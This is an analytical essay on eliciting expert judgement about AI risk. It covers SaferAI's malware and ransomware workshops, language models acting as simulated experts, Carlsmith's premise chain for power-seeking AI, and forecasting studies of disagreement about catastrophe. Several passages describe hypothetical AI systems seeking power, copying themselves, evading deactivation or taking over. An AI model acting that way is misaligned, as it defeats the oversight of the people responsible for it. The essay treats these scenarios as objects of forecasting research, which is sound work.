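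Cooke and Goossens's standard reply to experts who say they can't answer without more information is to estimate under the study's assumptions and let the answer reflect their uncertainty about everything else. This is sensible when the missing information is next year's weather, but not when the expert doesn't know what the question means. An expert who thinks two readings are equally likely would give a figure halfway between the answers to each, which answers neither question. The organiser should therefore first find out which kind of information the expert is missing.

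The choice of method also depends on what can be tested. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a dispute over whether test questions measure the right skill, which was still unresolved after 25 years of use. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that such questions mostly reward people who are good at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows less about the subject could outscore a specialist. Cooke replies that weighting experts by their answers is meant to reward good calibration, and that he sees no reason why it shouldn't carry over to the questions that matter.

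Relevant test questions may be hard to find for an earthquake stronger than any on record in the region. Cooke and Goossens accept that a study without such questions can't achieve a rational consensus and should fall back on one of the other aims. So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. A panel could use the committee's workshops to find out what its members mean, then use test questions, where good ones exist, to decide how much weight to give each member.

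### What an auditor can check

Cooke and Goossens insist that competent reviewers must be able to reproduce a study's results. Reviewers can recalculate the weights from the experts' answers, but a hazard list or diagram is harder to reproduce because two careful people may produce different ones from the same documents.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods from systems safety, a field that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system interact, to an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. They write that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly have produced different diagrams of who controls what, and different sets of hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which aim to make an analyst's judgements auditable and don't claim to remove them.

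That expectation is untested, since they didn't give the sources to a second team. The ammonia teams' hazard lists give it some support, because they differed in detail but shared the main events. Both ammonia teams had also written down their assumptions, so Lauridsen and colleagues could audit their work and trace a 3,500-fold difference to 700 metres of pipe and about 8,700 hours of use a year.

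## Expert workshops on AI and cyber risk

An auditor could do something similar with the malware workshop that Murray and colleagues ran, because they published each expert's estimates from before and after every discussion. The estimates show that the experts split into two camps over what a test of an AI system means, and roughly when the split began.

### Five exercises

The exercises came from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks in which the solver attacks or takes apart a piece of software to find a hidden string of text. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each task, and Murray and colleagues chose five tasks with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of creating malware if the language model could solve that task but nothing harder. The 25% baseline for criminals without a model came from forecasters in another study.

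The two-hour workshop took place online. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven finished, including two whose answers the organisers later excluded for misreading the question. The published estimates also cover seven people, but only five of them answered for every exercise. If the other two are the ones who left early, the excluded answers are missing from the record, and nobody else can check how those participants misread the question.

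The organisers divided the experts into two groups, A and B, and separated those from the same organisation. The table gives each group's average estimate before and after its five-minute discussion.

| Exercise | Fastest team | A before | A after | B before | B after | Everyone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 min | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| Exploit a flaw in a network program | 42 min | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% | 36% |
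| Get past restrictions on Python code | 123 min | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Escape from a Python "sandbox" | 244 min | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% | 48% |
| Get past a web firewall | 330 min | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) raised the criminals' chances to between 30% and 35%. Later systems are far more capable, so the figure is a poor guide to today's risk, but how the experts understood the question is still of interest.

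### From 75% to 30%

Group B's average for the malicious script fell sharply because one expert went from 75% before the discussion to 30% after it. The table doesn't include a reason. The expert may have misread the question, perhaps by overlooking the 25% baseline, or may have given way to two colleagues who had written 25% and 25.5%. Before discussing the next exercise, the same expert wrote 25.1%, which looks like the baseline plus a tiny allowance for the model. Someone who still privately believed in 75% would probably not have started so low on a harder task. This makes a corrected misreading more likely, though a person who has just been the odd one out may also become cautious.

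One expert also seems to have read the third exercise differently from the organisers. This expert and another member of Group A gave it lower final estimates than the second exercise, although it had taken the fastest humans about three times as long. The expert thought getting past the Python restrictions was more tedious than creative, and doubted that a model able to do it could also do other, more useful tasks. But the organisers were using the exercises as a scale of difficulty, on which a model that can solve the third can normally solve the second, so the criminals' chance shouldn't fall. The expert seems to have estimated the value of one particular skill, while the organisers wanted the value of a general level of ability. The organisers had asked the experts to assume that "this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve", which doesn't quite mean that the model can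 solve all the easier ones.

This expert may also have understood the ladder but not believed in it. Several participants pointed out that a task can take people a long time because it is tedious or needs obscure knowledge. To distinguish the two possibilities, the organisers could have asked for one estimate assuming that the model solves every easier task, and another assuming only that it solves this one.

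### Two views of a benchmark

By the last exercise, the three remaining members of Group A were at 70%, 70% and 75%, while both remaining members of Group B were at 38%. The overall mean was 58%, about 12 points from the closest individual estimate. The mean also depended on who happened to stay to the end. With two people holding Group A's average view and three holding Group B's, it would have been about 51%.

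Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such difficult problems would help them greatly. Group B thought these exercises were neat, isolated puzzles, whereas making real malware involves many connected problems. Its members also thought few criminals would know how to use a model effectively.

Some of this difference comes from different beliefs about how well puzzles predict real attacks. Some may come from different readings of the question, because it didn't specify how skilled the criminals were with language models, and the groups seem to have pictured different ones. Before the last exercise, one member of Group B wrote that, following the discussion, the question was "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" and not so much whether the task was hard. The expert's number hardly moved (33% for the fourth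 exercise, then 37%), so only the written rationale reveals that the expert had changed what the estimate was about.

Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to each group converging on its own rationale during discussion, but the experts may have differed from the start. Before the first discussion, all four members of Group A gave estimates between 27% and 35%, while two of the three in Group B stayed close to the baseline. Before discussing the second exercise, when the groups had talked for five minutes in total, everyone in Group A gave at least 35% and everyone in Group B gave at most 30%.

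The gap changed little during most of the later discussions. It went from 16 points to 14 in the second exercise, from 10 to 9 in the third, and from 33 to 34 in the last. It grew substantially only in the fourth, from 18 to 25, mainly because one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%. The discussions may still have contributed to the gap, since an argument heard in one exercise could influence the private estimates in the next. But the sample is too small to tell. If five people with fixed opinions were split at random into groups of three and two, there would be a one-in-five chance that the groups' estimates wouldn't overlap.

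If the experts had each estimated all five exercises alone before the groups met, the organisers could have seen how much of the disagreement existed before the discussions. This might also have reduced the pressure some participants reported feeling to raise their estimate with each exercise because the tasks kept getting harder.

The split was probably the workshop's most useful finding. Murray and colleagues describe an inference gap between test results and real attacks, and argue that more exercises of the same kind wouldn't close it. They recommend trials that measure how much a model helps people with the actual step in an attack.

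### From one node to ten

Malware is only one step in an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine complete risk models. SaferAI, the organisation behind both studies, estimated the yearly damage from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

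Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The organisers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, and experienced forecasters led the online discussion.

The model had ten nodes, and the experts judged each one for five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates per round. Each set had the protocol's three values and a level of confidence, for a total of 200 numbers. The experts also had boxes for their reasons, and they left about 13% of these empty.

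Murray and colleagues considered a more detailed tree of possible attacks, but thought it might require more estimates than they could obtain. The simpler model made the individual questions harder. For example, an attacker may move between machines several times, and the experts had to give one probability covering all of those moves.

When they discussed this node, they noticed that it also covered different routes, since an attacker might exploit a software flaw or trick an employee. They thought even a modest model could help trick an employee, but only a strong one could help exploit a flaw, and they found it hard to average over the two. This could have led to a false disagreement like the surveyors'. The method allows a step to be divided into alternative techniques, so the organisers could have given each route its own node, though this would have required more estimates.

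The discussion of how many criminals would take part revealed a structural difference in the experts' thinking. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. One gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a coding assistant can't provide. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old software that anyone can download. Another suggestion was that established criminals would switch to this kind of attack.

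The study also takes every value in a given simulation run from the same expert, which avoids the mistake Clara and Dev's panel made with the cellar. The final distribution therefore preserves each expert's set of answers, but readers who see only its mean will still miss the disagreement.

### More spread in quantities than in probabilities

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as they considered more capable AI, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

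Murray and colleagues point out that this may be an effect of the scale. The baseline chance of getting into a company's system was 60%, so even a perfect assistant could multiply it by at most 1.67 (1 / 0.60). The number of criminals has no comparable limit. Experts who think AI will transform ransomware and experts who think it will merely help could therefore all estimate a step's probability at between 80% and 100%, but differ tenfold on how many people will try. Similar probability estimates are poor evidence that the experts share a mental model.

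Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, which they consider a reasonable response to finding oneself in the minority. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation could indicate overconfidence, but the surveyor who knew about the drains would also have had a low correlation, because he had good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate.

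One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value, as though AI would hinder the criminals. Murray and colleagues suggest the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may have interpreted the quantity more narrowly. The estimate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Language models as panellists

For the other eight risk models, SaferAI used simulated experts instead of a human panel. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas to imitate, including a network defender and a malware analyst, and asked for estimates from each persona. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

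On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so if the simulated figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human ones, the total would be an eighth of the human total. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

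The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. The agreement could be genuine, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the five characters may have been too similar. A second round hardly changed the quality of the estimates, so they used only one round.

Other researchers have since run a fuller Delphi procedure with language models. Five simulated experts, all run on the same model, answer in two rounds. Between rounds, another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises their answers and reasons. The researchers used GPT-5.1 for one panel and Claude Opus 4.1 for another, and repeated both of SaferAI's studies.

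In the malware study, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 5 percentage points of Group A's on average, while the two human groups differed by about 17 points. The Claude panel's estimates were about 13 points higher than Group A's on average. Neither panel was close to Group B, so a study with only simulated experts would probably have missed the workshop's main disagreement. Close agreement is also easy to achieve when the question supplies a baseline. Someone who answered 25% for every exercise, without reading any of them, would have been within about 6 points of Group B.

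Results are less encouraging when the experts share no such anchor. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared survey answers from six human security specialists with those from several language models playing expert characters. The specialists differed widely. The models rarely agreed with one another or with the specialists, and didn't reliably repeat their own answers. The paper recommends using such simulations to explore ideas, not to replace individual experts.

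### Can a simulated expert misread a question?

According to the information sheet for one question in the repeat of the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks. One could read this as the average among victims who pay, $550,000, or as the average across all victims, which is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

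The human panel started from a ransom of $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from $165,000, which is that ransom multiplied by a 30% chance that the victim pays. The larger figure was the correct input because the risk model already had a separate node for whether the victim pays. Entering the smaller one would count the 30% twice and make the expected ransom less than a third of what it should be.

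The researchers then asked the question again with clearer wording. The table shows each panel's median estimate, in thousands of dollars, before any discussion.

| Panel | Weakest AI, original wording | Weakest AI, clearer wording | Strongest AI, original wording | Strongest AI, clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 180 | 575 | 220 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 575 | 575 | 1,000 |
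| Human | 550 | not asked | 750 | not asked |

With the original wording, the Claude panel seems to expect smaller ransoms than the humans do, even when criminals have the strongest AI. With the clearer wording, it expects larger ones, a difference in belief that the misreading had hidden.

Simulated panellists can therefore differ in how they read a question, at least in the sense that they answer different questions. They also make this difference easier to measure. The hardest value to obtain in the formula that separates reading from belief is the answer someone would have given under another reading. A human who has already answered will remember their first answer, but the researchers can start a fresh copy of a simulated expert that has never seen the original wording.

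This raises a doubt about SaferAI's comparison. The $165,000 figure is exactly 70% below $550,000, which is also the largest shortfall that Murray and colleagues found in their simulated experts' quantities. They used a different model and different instructions, so this may be a coincidence. But one would want to know how the simulated experts interpreted each question before concluding that they are more conservative.

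### Rounds and reasons

The feedback between rounds didn't reliably correct the misreading. In the Claude panel, the one expert who started from $550,000 saw that the others' estimates were much lower, decided it was an outlier, and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A mediator that looked only for convergence would have preferred the Claude panel's behaviour.

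Across the whole ransomware questionnaire, the spread within the human panel fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. The spread in the Claude panel fell by about three-fifths, from 0.49 to 0.19. The GPT-5.1 panel started with little spread, which fell from 0.10 to 0.08. In the first round, answers from different characters on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while answers from the same character on different models differed by 4.8 points. The mediator's summary reduced the gap between characters to 0.5 points but left the gap between models at 4.4. The choice of character seems to matter less than the choice of model, so five simulated experts on one model are far from being five independent opinions.

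Written rationales were of limited help. In the Claude panel, none of the rationales for the ransom question mentioned $165,000. That figure appeared only in the text the model produced while working towards an answer, and a human panel leaves no such text.

The researchers also had a language model sort 1,862 human and simulated rationales by eleven patterns of reasoning, such as naming a technical limit or expressing uncertainty. The panel and the question accounted for 27.1% of the variation in how much the experts thought AI would change each value. Adding the reasoning patterns raised this to 28.9%.

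The estimates of the number of criminals show why the patterns explained so little. Both simulated panels argued that law enforcement, the capacity of the gangs and a crowded market would limit how many people could join in, but they set those limits at very different levels. From a baseline of 10 groups, the GPT-5.1 panel ended with a median of 27 for the strongest AI and the Claude panel with 175. The human median was 30. Analysts who give a reason on a form should therefore also be asked how much difference it makes.

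The members of a simulated panel have no separate knowledge to contribute. A language model can play a surveyor with thirty years' experience, but it hasn't watched the drains back up on a particular street. A panel that only fills in values, whether human or simulated, also doesn't address disagreement about the diagram. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that people disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of key parameters. They treat the choice of elicitation method as an open question.

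A simulated panel may be more useful for testing a questionnaire before human experts see it. Running the whole ransomware questionnaire with the GPT-5.1 panel cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, whereas the human study required weeks or months of experts' time. Organisers could look for questions on which the simulated panel's members start from different figures, and clarify those questions. The human experts would then have more of their one meeting to discuss bitcoin deposits.

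## Forecasts of AI catastrophe made premise by premise

Ransomware gangs leave records, so SaferAI had data for some of the values in its models. Nobody has a record of AI systems taking power from humanity, and a forecaster who wants a probability for that has to build it almost entirely out of judgments. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises, each of which assumes that all the earlier ones are true:

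1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems. These AI systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion (advanced), make and carry out plans (planning), and understand what they could gain from power over people (strategically aware).
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to use.
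4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which roughly means that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

The premises form a single path through an event tree, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities along that path. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each first wrote a review alone. They then challenged each other's views on a shared platform and made the final updates to their forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the medians of these final forecasts.

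| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Much harder to build safe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
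| Stated total | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. Their total is lower because the last three premises multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. The stated totals alone don't show this difference. These forecasts predate most of today's AI agents, so the figures for the early premises are out of date, but the chain of premises still shows where the two sides disagreed.

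The superforecasters' stated total is five times the product of their medians for the individual premises, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 5% and 40%, another 40% and 5%, and the third 5% and 5%. Their totals are 2%, 2% and 0.25%, so the median total is 2%. But the median for each premise is 5%, and multiplying those gives 0.25%.

### Forty per cent, six per cent and one per cent

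Good Judgment asked separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do any mental task people can. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for the chain of premises.

The two figures don't contradict each other, since the 2200 deadline allows another 130 years for a catastrophe. Even a figure below 1% wouldn't have proved a contradiction, because some of the catastrophes in the chain might involve APS systems that fall short of AGI. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance. That gap may be reasonable if AGI is a much higher bar, or the forecasters may not have compared the two definitions. A proper check would use the same kind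 of system, the same kind of catastrophe and the same date, and vary only whether forecasters answer a single question or a series of steps.

### Flammable tables

The premise about "strong incentives" is easy to misread because Carlsmith uses the phrase in an unusual way. If people will buy tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Incentives to build APS systems can therefore be strong because the systems' planning is useful, because current techniques make them the cheapest option, or because developers can't easily stop planning from emerging in a sophisticated system.

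Suppose a reviewer gives a 50% chance that companies will want AI systems that plan, and a further 30% chance that they will get such systems as a side effect of wanting something else. Her estimate should be 80% if she uses Carlsmith's sense of "incentives", but it will be 50% if she uses the everyday sense. Replacing 80% with 50% lowers Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 3.2%. The everyday sense also leaves out the cases where planning emerges without anyone asking for it, which may be among the more dangerous ones.

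In a footnote, Carlsmith acknowledges that people who dispute a premise may interpret it differently. He thinks the overall probability that humanity will lose power by 2070 is less ambiguous. This is a reason to ask for the overall probability as well as one for each premise, and it counts against the view that finer nodes are always clearer. He also encourages readers to choose their own threshold for advanced capabilities, milestone for AI progress and definition of existential catastrophe. This helps readers work out what they think, but it makes two people's answers hard to compare.

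One superforecaster gave two forecasts, one for each of two possible definitions of "strategic awareness". The two forecasts distorted the median in the published spreadsheet, so Carlsmith, after discussion with Good Judgment, replaced them with their average. The spreadsheet originally listed another reviewer's answer to several questions as 0.01%, although the text of the review suggested answers such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer at all. The spreadsheet now gives those instead.

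Premises can also change when other people restate them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and notes that they aren't identical. Its claim about power-seeking is only that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. An AI that stole a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time might satisfy that claim, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, so someone may consistently accept one and reject the other.

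Analysts can also disagree about the sixth premise for moral reasons. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The first three kinds correspond roughly to differences of reading, belief and structure, but moral disagreements fit none of these. Two people can picture the same future, in which AI systems run the world and leave humanity comfortable but powerless, and disagree only about how bad it is. They could then assign the sixth premise probabilities of 95% and 40%, and no forecasting record would show which of them is right.

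### Do long chains push the total down?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised arguments of this form as the "multiple stage fallacy", partly because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get a combined probability above about 53% from six premises (0.9⁶), or about 28% from twelve, even if every premise is nearly certain.

People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already caused damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, so many safeguards must have failed. A forecaster who misreads the premise by ignoring this condition and starts from the world as it is might write 5% instead of 40%. With Carlsmith's other figures, the overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. The superforecasters' median for this premise was also 5%, but they may well have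 had the conditions in mind and still expected people to regain control.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

He answers the general objection by saying that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a version with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence against the bias, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions. When he put low and high estimates into the six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%,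 and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The superforecasters' 1% is at the bottom of that range.

Adding premises to a chain can lower the total probability, because each premise is another thing that has to happen. In the fault trees for cars that won't start, extra branches raised the total because each was another way to fail. Whoever draws the diagram may therefore be able to raise the total by subdividing causes or lower it by subdividing steps. Good Judgment sensibly asked the superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

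### Eight weeks of argument

The superforecasters assessed premises that someone else had chosen. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people who disagreed to find the questions that divided them. In a tournament the year before, the institute had found a large gap between experts and superforecasters, but critics suspected that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other. One participant said his group had barely argued.

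*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, while the concerned participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants wrote on a forum and had regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view.

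The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said.

These figures aren't comparable with those for Carlsmith's chain, because here an existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a population below a million or an economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world where AI systems rule over eight billion powerless people would very probably count as a catastrophe under Carlsmith's definition, but it wouldn't count here unless the economy collapsed. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly by moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and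 may have been just as worried as before. A reader of the study said he largely shared the concerned group's fears but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and he found the focus on extinction confusing.

### Looking for the questions that matter

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Together with the participants, they collected about 250 ideas for cruxes that the world would settle by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining value with

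P(catastrophe if no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes)] / [1 − P(yes)].

The question that most reduced disagreement between the two sides was whether a group that tests AI systems, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that these systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Yael, a concerned participant (the names are aliases), gave this a 31.5% chance. She put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% overall and at 30.5% if the answer was yes, which implies 19.4% if it was no. Blake, a sceptic, gave it a 15% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.2% either way.

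Their disagreement of 22.7 points would grow to 30.3 if the answer is yes and shrink to 19.2 if it is no. The study combines their probabilities for the event into a shared figure of 22%, which makes the expected disagreement about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who score questions on a logarithmic scale, report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. If the alarming result has the 31.5% chance Yael gives it, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The question should narrow the gap mainly because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does, and if he is right, she will probably end up less worried.

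The table gives the expected reduction in disagreement for the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. A minus sign means the question would increase their disagreement.

| Question | Reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation (one-hour version) | 5.35% |
| The same, in a ten-minute version | 5.69% |
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 2.11% |
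| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI that has sought power | 2.01% |
| Computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 1.43% |
| US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 0.09% |
| Economic growth above 15% in a year, by 2070 | −5.34% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | −10.33% |

The percentages can't simply be added together, since nobody gave forecasts that assumed several of these events at once. Small reductions were also to be expected, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, and what happens in the seven years to 2030 may be little guide to the seventy that follow.

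The bottom row shows that the two sides relied on different authorities. The five researchers all work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If they halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

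### What would count as a yes

Several participants complained about the wording of the questions. One wrote that a forecast varied "massively" depending on what counted as resisting shutdown. A sceptic pointed out that an AI might only barely have all three abilities in the question about testers, and that an AI with those abilities in the wild might not use them. After publication, a reader asked whether evading deactivation meant renting space for spare copies from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which he thought much harder.

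The median concerned participant gave this event a 40% chance in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. The wording differed very slightly between the versions, and participants had more time to think in the longer one, so it's unclear which caused the difference.

Rosenberg and colleagues mention that beliefs could affect how people read such a question. Someone who already expects dangerous AI may take "an AI resists being shut down" to mean a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that happens to meet the wording. Each then reports what they would conclude from the event they imagined. The sceptic's small change in forecast and the concerned participant's large one could therefore come from different events, and if the question resolves yes in 2030, the event might not be what either had imagined. Describing a borderline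 case and a clear one, and asking for a forecast for each, would help to separate the two readings.

The conditional questions could also be read in two ways. If a participant imagines governments passing strict AI regulations while everything else stays the same, the regulations may reduce the risk. If she asks what sort of world would pass them, she may conclude that AI has become frightening and raise her estimate. The question about new pumps at the plant had the same ambiguity. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took the second reading, and say their results therefore can't show whether people thought the events themselves would be good or bad.

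### What remained

The two sides don't seem to have disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everybody and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately but read a forecasting question differently from the person who made the argument.

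The two sides were closer than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

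That last question is ambiguous too. A reader wondered whether it covered a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that serve them faithfully, or gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Such differences in interpretation could explain some of the 405 years, though it would take many of them to explain most of it. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest to broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Neither starting point had its own node among the short-term questions, but both emerged in the study because participants could also talk and write freely.

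### Putting rival views into one map

A chain of premises describes only one path to catastrophe. Someone who expects catastrophe from the interaction of many simple systems that don't plan would have to reject Carlsmith's second premise, and so would look like an optimist. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by mapping the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on one another. The project built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, as well as a literature review and conversations with experts.

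The map starts with general beliefs about AI and the analogies people use to think about it. It then covers the routes to highly capable machines, whether progress will come in sudden jumps, and whether trained systems will develop goals of their own. Other parts cover the effects of safety research and how people might lose control. The map also includes the possibility that advanced intelligence will be spread across many systems that don't act as agents, so the person who fears simple systems can represent that view on it.

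This addresses a weakness of ASI-PATH, which had no path for an AI whose good goals turn bad. Two people can accept the same map and give different values to "progress comes in sudden jumps". What looked like a disagreement between whole theories is then a disagreement about one node, provided they mean the same thing by "sudden". A map drawn from the published debate will leave out whatever the debate has missed.

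The project presents its software as an initial version that can take in probabilities, and offers the map as a way to improve discussion. Improving discussion seems a more realistic use than a full elicitation, because a panel would need far longer to give conditional probabilities for every hypothesis than the ransomware experts needed for ten nodes. A panel could instead use the map to choose a few nodes to discuss, and ask every member what is missing from it.

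### Letting a panel decide whether AGI exists

Organisers can also leave a disputed term to a vote. One crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned side would decide. If the panel said yes, the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such changes may mostly reflect how closely participants expect the experts' opinions to follow the real risk.

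A panel could decide in the same way whether AGI exists. The organisers could define AGI as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and ask forecasters when most of the panel will agree that it exists.

The vote would determine how the forecast resolves. The question passes the clarity test because a clairvoyant could answer it just by counting the votes, and nobody could later claim to have been right under a private definition. Voters could also consider evidence that no one can describe in advance, which a fixed list of tests might miss.

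Each panellist would still have to interpret the definition before voting. One may think an AI has surpassed psychotherapists when its patients recover faster, and another only when patients would choose it over a person. They may also disagree about whether teaching small children is mainly non-physical. Suppose 45 of 100 panellists think an AI meets the definition, and another ten would agree if "every occupation" allowed for a few odd exceptions. The panel's verdict on whether AGI exists would then depend on how those ten read "every".

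The forecasters would have to predict how the panel will read the definition as well as how the technology will develop. Two of them could both answer 2050 for different reasons. One might expect an AI to meet the definition in 2035, followed by 15 years of argument about whether it does. The other might expect no AI to meet it until 2049, when everyone will agree at once that one has. Their identical answers would be a poor guide for a government deciding when to have its safeguards ready. The form could ask for two dates, one for when an AI will meet the forecaster's own reading of the definition and one for when most of the panel will say that an AI has met it.
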